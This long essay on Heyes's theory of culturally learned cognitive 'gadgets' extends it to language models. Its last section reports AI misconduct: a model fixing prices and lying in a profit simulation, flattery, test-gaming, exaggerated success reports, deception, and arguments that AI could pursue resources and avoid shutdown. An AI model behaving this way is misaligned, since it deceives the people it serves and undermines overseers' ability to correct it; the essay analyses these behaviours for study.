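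Heyes suggests two experiments that could distinguish general learning from an inherited drive to match the group. Researchers could reward children for copying people they would otherwise be unlikely to copy, such as younger children, outsiders or people who seem careless. Children should learn to do this readily if general learning is responsible, but an inherited drive should make it difficult. Researchers could also reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. Heyes predicts that the children would then protest when a puppet copied the adult.

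As with the training studies of imitation, a reversal would be evidence against a rigid inherited drive but would not prove that the original tendency was learned.

Comparisons between societies give mixed support to both explanations. Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli reported in 2010 that children in Bushman communities in southern Africa copied pointless actions much as Australian children did. In 2015, however, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found little over-imitation among the children of Aka foragers in the Central African Republic, and more among Aka adults. We would not expect this result if a drive to copy appeared early in every society, but Heyes's explanation also needs evidence that Aka children receive fewer rewards for copying adults.

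### What the commentators disputed

Heyes answered several commentaries on her theory of norms in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022). The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised the most serious problem for the claim that norms involve a gadget. He suggested that people may think about norms the same way they think about anything else, and that only the subject differs. If so, culture supplies only grist, in the form of beliefs about right and wrong, and no new mechanism for thinking about them.

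Heyes concedes that Sterelny may be right. She favours the theory that people reason about permission and obligation with learned sets of rules, such as "if the precondition is satisfied, then the action may be taken". These rules apply to any norm, just as a reading mechanism applies to any text. But most of the evidence comes from one reasoning puzzle and from Western participants, and specialists still disagree about it.

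The psychologists Marco Schmidt, Amrisha Vaish and Hannes Rakoczy defended a third possibility. They think norms develop from shared intentionality, the inherited ability to share goals and attention that Tomasello emphasises. This ability is specific to humans but not to norms. Heyes praises their experiments but objects that few of them test the theory against a simpler one that makes a different prediction.

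Other commentators, Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), wanted to take Heyes's approach further. In *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes*, they argue that people also acquire their way of thinking about groups from culture. Heyes welcomes the idea but says her theory does not need it, because even people who inherit a tendency to think in terms of groups could learn how to think about norms. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that any single system explains why people follow norms. On their view, imitation, fear of punishment and a sense of duty could each maintain the same custom.

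The philosopher Jonathan Birch and the psychologist Jordan Theriault complained that Heyes had said far too little about feelings, including the pressure people feel to do what a norm requires. She agreed, and described herself as "a psychologist of thinking rather than feeling". But she is not convinced that obligation has a feeling of its own. When she imagines being torn over whether to follow a norm, she feels the same discomfort as when she can't decide whether to switch queues in a supermarket.

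### Are emotions learned too?

To explain how norms come to motivate people, Heyes relies on psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory that the brain constructs emotions. In this theory, signals from the body produce feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant and more or less intense. People turn these into particular emotions by interpreting them with concepts they have learned. A child who has kept all the sweets might at first feel only a vague discomfort. Once she has learned what guilt is, she experiences the discomfort as guilt, and she can then punish herself for breaking a norm even when nobody else knows.

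The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp defended the opposite view, that mammals inherit several distinct emotional systems. His main evidence was that electrical stimulation of particular sites deep in the brain produces organised behaviour resembling fear or rage in many species. This is hard to explain if fear and rage are only interpretations of a general unpleasant feeling, although it does not show what the animals experience. The evidence matters less for guilt and shame, since people need some idea of a standard before they can feel they have fallen short of it. Humans could therefore inherit fear and anger and still learn guilt. Even in Barrett's theory, people do not learn the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings from their culture.

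### Fear and the growth of the starter kit

Heyes herself has proposed adding to the inherited motives. Grossmann (2022), in *The human fear paradox*, argued that human infants are more fearful than young chimpanzees and that natural selection favoured this because frightened infants receive more care. Dwyer and Heyes (2023), in *Fearfulness*, found his case convincing and added greater fearfulness to the genetic starter kit.

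Grossmann also thinks that fearfulness helped make humans more caring, and Dwyer and Heyes explain how this could happen through learning. Like imitation in Heyes's theory, emotional contagion depends on links between what a person observes and what she feels. A baby can learn these links when she hears herself crying while upset, when a parent copies her expression, or when she and other people react to the same event. A more fearful baby cries more, so she has more chances to learn what distress looks and sounds like. Later, seeing another person in distress upsets her, which gives her a reason to help.

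Fear also speeds up learning about danger. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the learning rate is higher for more striking events. At the rate of 0.2 used in the earlier imitation example, three pairings bring a link to about 0.49 of its maximum. If a more fearful baby has a rate of 0.4, seeing an adult recoil from a spider three times brings the link between spiders and danger to 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78 of the maximum. A small inherited difference in temperament can therefore greatly affect what people learn.

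Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2023) dispute the premise, arguing that Grossmann has too little evidence that humans are more fearful than other apes. *Heightened fearfulness in infants is not adaptive* (2023) cites evidence that children seen as fearful tend to do worse later, and that parents respond to all of a baby's emotions, not just those that look like fear. If the critics are right, Dwyer and Heyes's account of how babies learn to share other people's distress could still be correct, but inherited fearfulness would not explain why humans became so cooperative.

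### From norms to values

Cecilia Heyes says on her All Souls College page (*Professor Cecilia Heyes*, 2026) that she is extending her framework to motivation and value, including "what we want, care about, and regard as important". The page does not include her argument for this extension. Of the publications listed there, *Rethinking Norm Psychology* is the closest to this subject.

Rigoli and Lennon give a more detailed account of how culture could shape values, using medieval French serfs as an example. A lord who punishes disobedience gives serfs a reason to obey, and through conditioned reinforcement obedience can come to seem good in itself. Serfs also see their neighbours obeying and adopt the same goal, and stories pass on the lesson to people who have never been punished. If the lords lost their power, new rewards would start to change what people valued, but imitation would slow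 the change because older people would still act on the old values. The rewards and values in this example are hypothetical, so it illustrates the theory but does not test it.

This theory explains how people could learn values through general processes, starting from things they inherit a tendency to find pleasant or painful. But a serf who learns to value obedience has gained a new goal, not necessarily a new mechanism for forming goals. For motivation to involve gadgets in Heyes's sense, culture would also have to change how people come to want things. Guilt is the best candidate so far, because a person who has learned to feel it can become motivated to follow almost any norm she accepts, even one she has just heard of.

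## What language models learn from text: contents or mechanisms

Heyes argues that children learn about minds and norms largely through conversation, so how they learn language matters a lot to her account. Language is also the ability children most clearly share with AI language models, which learn from text people wrote. Studying these models can show what at least one kind of learner gets from language without inheriting any grammar, though not how children learn to talk.

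### Language as a gadget

Chomsky proposed that children master grammar so reliably because they inherit a Universal Grammar, a set of principles common to all human languages. In a standard example, English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front. Children rarely make the mistake of moving the first one, which would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence rather than the order of its words. Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences of this kind to learn this, so they must be born expecting grammar to depend on structure.

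Heyes prefers the account of the cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater. *Language as Shaped by the Brain* (2008) argues that languages have adapted to brains more than brains have adapted to languages. Children pass on the constructions they find easier to learn and remember. After many generations, the surviving constructions suit the way people process information in general. A child who guesses how a new kind of sentence works is then often right, because earlier children with similar brains made similar guesses. Christiansen and Chater argue, as Heyes does, that the rules of particular languages change too fast for genes to adapt to them, though this leaves open whether genes have adapted to what all languages share.

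Sentences are sequences, so a general ability to learn sequences could explain much of language learning. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of an artificial language made of a few three-syllable words, with no pauses between them. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one. At the end of a word, any of three other words could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability of one third. The infants could later tell the words from strings that crossed a word boundary, using only these probabilities. Infants can do the same with musical tones. Adults who are good at learning patterns in nonsense sequences also tend to be better at understanding complicated sentences. The adult finding is only a correlation, however, and mastering grammar requires much more than finding word boundaries.

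Chomsky's argument is stronger if adults seldom correct children's grammar. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents mostly responded to whether a child's sentence was true, not whether it was grammatical. But Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) found that parents often repeat a faulty sentence in its correct form. A child who says "He falled" may hear "Yes, he fell", which continues the conversation and supplies the right word. This kind of help can't be essential everywhere. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (2020) found that adults in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico spoke directly to young children for only a few minutes an hour, yet the children reached early speech milestones at about the usual ages.

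People who start a language as adults rarely master its grammar as well as those who start in childhood. Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker (2018) estimated from about 670,000 people's answers to an online quiz that the ability to learn grammar declines sharply from about the age of 17. This might happen because a special mechanism for language switches off, because the brain becomes less flexible in general, or because the first language interferes with the second. To examine the last possibility, Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one language and introduced another later. The late start did not make the second language harder to learn unless the researchers also made the models' existing connections harder to change. Experience with a first language is therefore not enough to cause the decline in this kind of learner. If human brains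 lose flexibility as they mature, that inherited change could affect all learning, not just language.

The gene FOXP2 matters for language, but it may do so by affecting how brains learn sequences and habits of every kind. It once seemed to be direct evidence for an inherited grammar, because a mutation in it causes severe problems with speech and grammar in about half the members of a British family known as KE. But the affected relatives also have trouble making sequences of mouth movements, and many other animals have versions of the gene. Christiane Schreiweis and colleagues (2014) gave mice the human version, and the mice became quicker at turning what they had learned in a maze into a habit. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues (2018) found no sign of the recent natural selection on FOXP2 that an earlier study had reported.

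This evidence neither requires nor rules out an inherited mechanism for grammar. The Nicaraguan signers are the strongest evidence here against the view that children simply absorb the language around them, because the younger pupils ended up with a richer language than the one they had received. Something in the learners contributed structure, and Chomsky and his critics still dispute whether it was specific to language.

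### Grammar without inherited rules

A language model is a neural network, a large collection of simple connected units. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the connections to make the correct tokens more probable. Nobody programs in rules of grammar, but models still learn, for example, that "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular.

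This weakens the argument that no general learner could acquire grammar from examples, but models have far more examples than children do. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by the age of ten. GPT-3, the model studied in the paper, was trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times the upper estimate for a ten-year-old.

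The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what models can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words. The organisers reported that the best entries in the first round outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Presenting simple text before difficult text, as one might for a child, brought little benefit. In 2024 the most successful entry combined predicting the next word with filling in missing words, and entries that used more computing power generally did better. So a learner without built-in grammar can learn a lot from a human quantity of words. But many entries go over the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Much of the text is also written, and children learn to talk before they can read.

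Chomsky also objects that models would learn languages no human could, so their success reveals nothing about human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small models on altered versions of English. In one version, the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb, a counting rule that no known language uses. The models learned this version less well than one that kept the marker next to the verb. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of languages and found that in most cases a model learned the impossible version as easily as the real one. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models could largely, but not completely, separate real languages from impossible ones. These results don't settle whether prediction alone favours the languages humans speak.

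### Models as cultural technologies

A model that writes grammatical sentences might still be only an excellent store of what people have written. Text certainly gives a model facts, phrases and opinions, which Heyes calls grist. The dispute is about whether training on text also builds what she calls mills, the mechanisms that process the grist.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare models to libraries, printing and markets. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although none of them understands the whole economy. Farrell and colleagues think a model similarly summarises a huge body of text and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect consulting thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues contrast models with intelligent agents,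 which observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. They think larger models of the same kind won't become agents.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, tested a related claim by asking children, adults and models to solve practical problems without the usual tool. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. People most often associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. Models were nearly as good as people at saying which objects normally go together, but worse at finding the new use. Yiu and colleagues concluded that models imitate well but innovate poorly. Models have changed so much since 2023 that these scores are no guide to what current ones can do.

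The general view persists despite these results. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), still call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), also reject the comparison with humanlike minds, though they use models to simulate people's opinions and acknowledge a mild tension between the two.

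Another reason for caution is how people respond to fluent text. Farrell, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), discusses Sperber's observation that people expect, from birth onwards, that speech will be relevant. Until recently, nearly all speech came from someone with something to communicate. Fluent text may therefore activate people's mindreading whether or not there is a mind behind it, much as a smiley activates face recognition.

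But a cultural technology can have specialised mechanisms. A medieval scribe passed on other people's writing and had a mechanism for reading it. Farrell and colleagues are persuasive about the role that language models play in society, but we can infer little from that role about what goes on inside the models.

Some critics think the training task settles that question, because a system that merely predicts the next token cannot be thinking. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers". Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet it produced organisms that can do much else. A simple objective can produce a complicated system if meeting that objective requires complicated abilities. This shows that the critics' argument fails, but not which abilities training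 has produced. Researchers have to look inside models to find that out.

### Mechanisms that training builds

One of the best-understood mechanisms is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in 2022. Language models contain components called attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorin Valk, a name that was not in the model's training data, and later repeats "Zorin". One head has already tagged each word with the word before it. A second head finds the word tagged "Zorin", which is "Valk", and makes "Valk" more likely to come next.

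In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads appeared quite suddenly early in training, just as the models got better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models made them worse at this. For larger models, most of the evidence was only that the two changes happened together.

An induction head is a mill in Heyes's sense, because it processes names and phrases that were not in the training text. The arrangement of the training data seems to matter as well as its content. Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of images of handwritten characters. The networks learned to use new examples when characters appeared in clusters, as words do in ordinary writing, and many characters were rare. This resembles Buskell's point about the abacus, that the form of information can build a mechanism. However, an induction head works on any repeated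 material, so it is an acquired mechanism but not a module. In that respect it is closer to a memory technique than to skilled reading.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms that specialise in one subject. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. In humans, each of these areas depends mainly on a different brain network.

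Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the units, or neurons, that mattered for a task, Han and colleagues estimated what would happen if a neuron behaved as it did for the other problem in the pair:

estimated effect = change in the neuron's activity × effect of each unit of activity on the answer

If a neuron's activity rose from 0.2 to 0.7, and each unit of activity shifted the model's preference between the answers by 4, the estimated effect would be 0.5 × 4 = 2. The researchers then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same area and 3.0% for tasks in different areas.

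The formula is only an approximation, so they also changed the activity of the selected neurons directly and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Area the neurons were important for | Average fall on other tasks in that area | Average fall on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

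Disrupting the language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left the models' reasoning largely intact. Disrupting the physical-reasoning neurons produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. Psychologists use the same kind of evidence when they study reading through the two types of dyslexia.

The separation is only partial, though. Two randomly chosen lists of neurons would overlap by far less than 1%, so even unrelated tasks had a good deal in common. Tasks in the same area may also look alike because they use similar words. Han and colleagues checked for this by controlling for similarity of meaning and by testing GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the divisions between kinds of reasoning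 come with the ability to solve the problems.

As with skilled reading, the specialisation came from learning, since the models started without these divisions. But the same research also gives evidence against treating specialisation as a sign of culture. Han and colleagues cite a study in which a network learned to recognise both faces and objects and split into two parts, though it was trained on photographs rather than anything like conversation. Learning several tasks may be enough to make a network specialise, wherever the tasks come from.

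### Reading minds from text alone

If people learn mindreading from conversation, text about people should teach a model at least some of it. Trott and colleagues examined this idea in a 2022 study. They wrote 12 new stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate and made 16 versions of each. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket while he watches or while he is away. The story ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the".

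The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two places:

log-odds = log p(original place) − log p(new place)

If the model gave "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10, the log-odds would be log 3, or about 1.1, and the model would count as choosing the box. A model sensitive to Sean's beliefs should have higher log-odds when he didn't see the move. GPT-3's were higher, and it favoured the correct place in 74.5% of the passages. The 613 people whose answers the researchers kept were right 82.7% of the time, and Sean's knowledge affected their answers in ways GPT-3's probabilities did not predict. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability but not all of it.

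Two details make the comparison less clear. First, the study excluded 513 people for failing simple questions about where the object was. Including them, accuracy among people who named one of the two places was 73.1%, about the same as GPT-3's. The exclusions were reasonable, because most of the failed answers named neither place, which suggests that those people were not paying attention. Second, this version of GPT-3 had received extra training in following instructions. The largest version without that training got 60.4% right when it completed the sentences itself, compared with 73.4% for the trained one, so some of the success might have come from the extra training rather than from language alone.

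A larger study makes that explanation less likely. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with public parameters on the same stories. Fourteen of them were sensitive to what the character knew. The average accuracy was 56.4%, little better than guessing, and the best model again scored 74.5%. Training in following instructions made no reliable difference, and one of the best models had no such training. Accuracy did rise with size, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The study didn't test the most advanced commercial models, and a high score from one of them would be harder to interpret because outsiders don't know what its training included.

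The 2026 study also found one effect that language could fully explain. Models tended to choose the original place more often when the last sentence said the character "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said he looks for it. People did the same, and the size of their effect was in the middle of the range for models. English speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt that something is true, so a learner can pick up the hint from how people use the word. Heyes believes children learn this sort of thing from conversation. Working out what Sean missed while he was away seems to require something more, and people clearly outperformed the models at it.

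### Failures on altered stories

A model can pass a familiar test because it knows the test. In 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as a six-year-old. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis had written 40 new tasks, so the model could not have memorised them word for word, but new stories can still follow an old pattern. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman altered a common task in 2023. In the original, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. GPT-3.5 passed this version, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, it often failed to recognise that the character could see the popcorn.

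These results come from 2023 models, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes, but they still illustrate how to tell a general ability from a narrow one. Ullman also concludes that a test may measure mindreading in people without measuring it in models. Trott and colleagues describe two more extreme positions. The first is that a model has mindreading if it behaves like a mindreader. The second is that no model could have it, because models have no bodies or social lives, but then no result could ever count as evidence. The 2022 study recommends the approach some researchers take with apes, using many different tests with different clues, because a learner that relies on surface patterns should fail some of them.

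Even consistent success would not show what kind of process produces it. Trott and colleagues note that Heyes's term "submentalising" might describe whatever humans and models have in common.

Researchers have therefore tried to find the process itself. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that most affected performance on false-belief tasks, excluding those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters greatly reduced its scores on these tasks, while random changes did not.

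The other results suggest that the study found something mindreading depends on, rather than a mechanism for mindreading. The same changes made models worse at copying a sequence accurately and at general knowledge questions. Many of the sensitive parameters were involved in keeping track of the order of words, and in a model that handled word order differently, Wu and colleagues found no small set of parameters that had this effect. Mindreading depends on order because anyone who loses track of the order of events can't work out whether Sean left before Anna moved the book.

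Better controls can help separate the two. Neuroscientists locate mindreading in the brain by comparing stories about a false belief with stories about a picture that contains false information. Both require people to keep a representation separate from the facts, but only the false-belief stories concern a mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models and argues that they integrate mindreading with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

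*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) also found units that responded more to stories about minds, but the average difference was only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for units that responded more to mathematics. The model's training included an objective meant to produce brain-like regions, so the regions did not arise from learning about the world alone. Han and colleagues' results, which did not depend on such an objective, also show the smallest effect for social reasoning. Models seem to have specialised less for minds than for language or mathematics.

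### Heyes's criteria applied to models

Heyes developed her criteria for human abilities, so applying them to models is an extrapolation. The following interpretation of the evidence is not a finding of any of these studies.

Language in models meets the criterion of specialisation well, because disrupting its neurons does little damage elsewhere. Mindreading meets it only weakly.

Dependence on culture is harder to judge. During pretraining, a model that learns only from text has no direct contact with the world, and so no nurture in Heyes's sense. It can learn that wet stones are slippery only because somebody wrote it down. Everything it learns depends on culture, so that dependence isn't evidence that mindreading in particular is a gadget. The lack of a body may also leave gaps that more text would not fill. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a continuing dispute about whether a system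 can learn what words mean without experiencing the things they refer to.

A more informative test would change the cultural input. Researchers could train two sets of models on equal amounts of text, but remove words such as "think" and sentences about other people's beliefs from the text used for one set. This would resemble the comparison of Nicaraguan signers, but without the differences in age and upbringing. If the models trained on less talk about minds did worse on false-belief stories but just as well on other tasks, that would be good evidence that mindreading in models depends on a particular kind of cultural input. The models would have to be fairly large, since the smallest ones in the 2022 study did no better than chance.

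Signature limits are currently the best evidence of how models learned. A limit is informative if it matches the learner's experience, as GPT-3.5's trouble with the transparent bag seems to. Writing about psychology has many stories in which a label misleads someone, but stories in which the label is wrong and everyone can see inside are rare. Children who had built the ability by watching people look into bags would probably not have this trouble. But a limit found in one model is evidence about that model, so researchers would have to test later models for it.

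The last criterion, inheritance by later learners, shows the greatest difference from Heyes's account. Developers can copy a trained model's parameters, which is like Heyes's imaginary "reading chip" and unlike the gradual shaping that people depend on. They also train some models on text that other models wrote, which is closer to teaching. But pretraining lacks most of what a human teacher does. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that adults adjust their help to what a child can almost do alone, and that the child later repeats this guidance to herself, first aloud and then silently. A model in pretraining is corrected after every prediction, far more often than any child, but nobody chooses its next sentence based on what it just got wrong.

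People also designed the system that does the learning. Engineers built in the attention heads that make induction heads possible, and developers keep the designs and training methods that work and abandon the rest. In Dennett's terms, much of the fit between a model and its task therefore comes from intelligent design. Cultural selection shaped the languages and stories in the training text, but there is no evidence that it has favoured one version of a mechanism inside models over another.

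By Heyes's definition, the specialised mechanisms found in models are not cognitive gadgets, even without the requirement that gadgets be distinctively human. They are closer to the acquired modules that Karmiloff-Smith described. They could resemble gadgets more closely if models learned mainly from other models and kept those models' versions of a mechanism, and if the versions that worked best spread to more models.

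## Four views of where a model's goals come from

A mechanism for language or social reasoning does not determine what a model uses it for. Yet models behave as though they were pursuing goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs.

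Behaviour is called goal-like here if it tends towards the same result in varied circumstances, whether or not the model has anything like a desire. Such behaviour has four common explanations. The model may have been playing a ruthless trader of the kind found in its training text. Training may have rewarded the model for high scores, however it got them. Lying may be useful to any system trying to make money. Or the only goal may have belonged to the people who asked for a profit.

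### Characters learned from text

Marks and colleagues argue that to predict a story well, a model has to represent what the characters know and want. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character chatbot users mostly deal with. On this view the goals belong to the Assistant, much as the desire for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to Shakespeare.

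A writer known as Janus set out the idea in the essay *Simulators* (2022), before it had its current name, and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues later described chatbots as playing roles. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* retells their comparison with the game of Twenty Questions. A person playing the game chooses an object and then answers questions about it. A model doesn't have to choose one. Its answers only have to be consistent, so many objects remain possible until late in the game. Similarly, a chatbot could play many characters at the start of a conversation, and what people type narrows them down. In Shanahan's view, it is "role play all the way down", so a chatbot that turns threatening has not revealed its true self.

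Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training works roughly like evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Bayes' rule, used in an earlier section to describe an infant's learning, can illustrate this. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious Assistant is ten times as likely as a helpful one to write code with a hidden security flaw. After three training examples of such code, the odds are 1,000 to 999, or about even. If the user in each example had asked for flawed code, a helpful Assistant would be just as likely to write it, and the odds would stay at 1 to 999. Marks and colleagues compare the first case to praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and the second to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

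The numbers are invented. Marks and colleagues also think a strict version of the idea is too strong, because post-training also creates some representations that the pretrained model lacked. But the calculation shows why they expect an example's framing to matter as much as the behaviour in it.

Marks and colleagues also expect models to pick up clichés. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it.

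Of the four views, this one comes closest to describing a gadget-like disposition, because on this view the behaviour comes from cultural input and should vary with it. The comparison is an inference, since Marks and colleagues do not mention Heyes. It is also imperfect, because the ability to simulate characters is a mill in her sense, but a particular character's interest in paperclips is grist. And unlike a child, who grows into one person, a model keeps many characters available.

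### Whether the Assistant is the only source of goals

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on where a model's goals come from. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In a view between these, a simple mechanism called a "router" selects which character to simulate.

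A router could produce a goal that no character has. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to search its characters for one that a given user finds engaging, even if none of them wants to engage anyone. A router could also make the model deceive people without simulating a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would answer honestly, but the system as a whole would still mislead the user.

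Marks and colleagues expect characters to explain most goal-like behaviour mainly because training tends to reuse what is already there. A pretrained model can simulate people pursuing many different aims, so adapting one of these simulated characters is easier than building a new source of goals. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. However, networks that start with random connections have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reward alone, with no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could make their account less complete. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is already an incomplete model of how AI behaves.

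### Tendencies that training rewards

According to the second view, a behaviour comes from the kind of training that strengthened it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who focuses on how brains learn, gives a version of this view in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), where he links four kinds of training to the faults he thinks they produce.

| What training favours | Typical fault | Byrnes's example |
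|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Human vices such as jealousy and spite | The Bing chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Answers that people prefer | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check, such as a software test | Satisfying the check by any available means | OpenAI's agents breaking into the company Hugging Face |
| Approval from another model | Trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Models that exaggerate their success on hard tasks |

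The first row gives the view that a model's goals come from characters learned from text, and the other three concern reward. Byrnes's rule of thumb is that more of one kind of training brings more of the fault associated with it. He adds that a model trained in several ways may behave differently depending on which kind of test it seems to be facing. Both claims are about behaviour, and he leaves open whether deeper motives lie behind it.

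Reward in post-training resembles an innate drive in one respect, because developers fix it in advance and it determines which behaviour grows stronger. But hunger is part of a person and lasts throughout life, whereas a separate program usually calculates a model's reward, and the finished model normally runs without it. Training leaves the model with something more like a habit or a learned preference, such as that of a Victorian child who still stands up when adults enter the room, even though they no longer care.

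The stage of training in which a model picks up a tendency is also an imperfect guide to where the tendency came from. Byrnes points out that developers can train a second model to imitate the outputs of a first model that learned to satisfy a checker by any means. The second model may become just as ruthless, even though its own training contained only imitation.

### Goals useful for almost any purpose

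A model might develop some behaviours even if its training text didn't describe them and no one rewarded them directly. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Philosophers call these goals instrumental because they are valuable only as means to other goals.

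Suppose, for example, that a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that the best one requires staying on. If staying on allows nine outcomes instead of three, the chance is nine in ten. Staying on is usually the better choice because more of the possible outcomes require it, even though the system places no value on staying on for its own sake.

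In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. They showed that most possible reward functions make it best to keep options open in a class of simplified decision problems. The theorems apply to systems that choose perfectly, and Turner and colleagues noted that learned behaviour is rarely perfect. Counting possible rewards also does not show which ones developers will use. For example, a model trained to stop when asked has a reward that is far from random.

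In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes gives a different argument for worrying about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. He thinks the only practical ways an AI could do something as difficult as founding a company are to imitate people who know how or to search for actions that bring about a result it is set up to prefer. He believes today's language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitation, and aren't ruthless because most of the people they imitate aren't. He thinks a system that searches for results is ruthless by default, because a rule against lying easily becomes a rule against getting caught lying.

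Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival. Byrnes largely agrees, but thinks imitation cannot produce superintelligence. Humans invented science and industry without outside examples to copy, and he doubts that models sealed off for thousands of years could do the same by imitation. One reader objected that a model might learn to pursue results while keeping the humanlike goals it got from text. Byrnes replied that the text's influence would fade as the model came to depend on whatever process selected its new ideas. No one has tested either position on models sealed off in this way.

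Instrumental goals are neither inborn nor cultural, but they cannot fully explain what a system does. They are means to some end, and that end has to come from training text, reward or a user's instructions.

### No goals of the model's own

Farrell, Gopnik and others take the fourth view, comparing models to libraries and markets. A library can help someone plan a robbery without having any goal of its own. On this view, a model that lies to raise profits has drawn on what people have written about business, and the goal belongs to whoever set the task.

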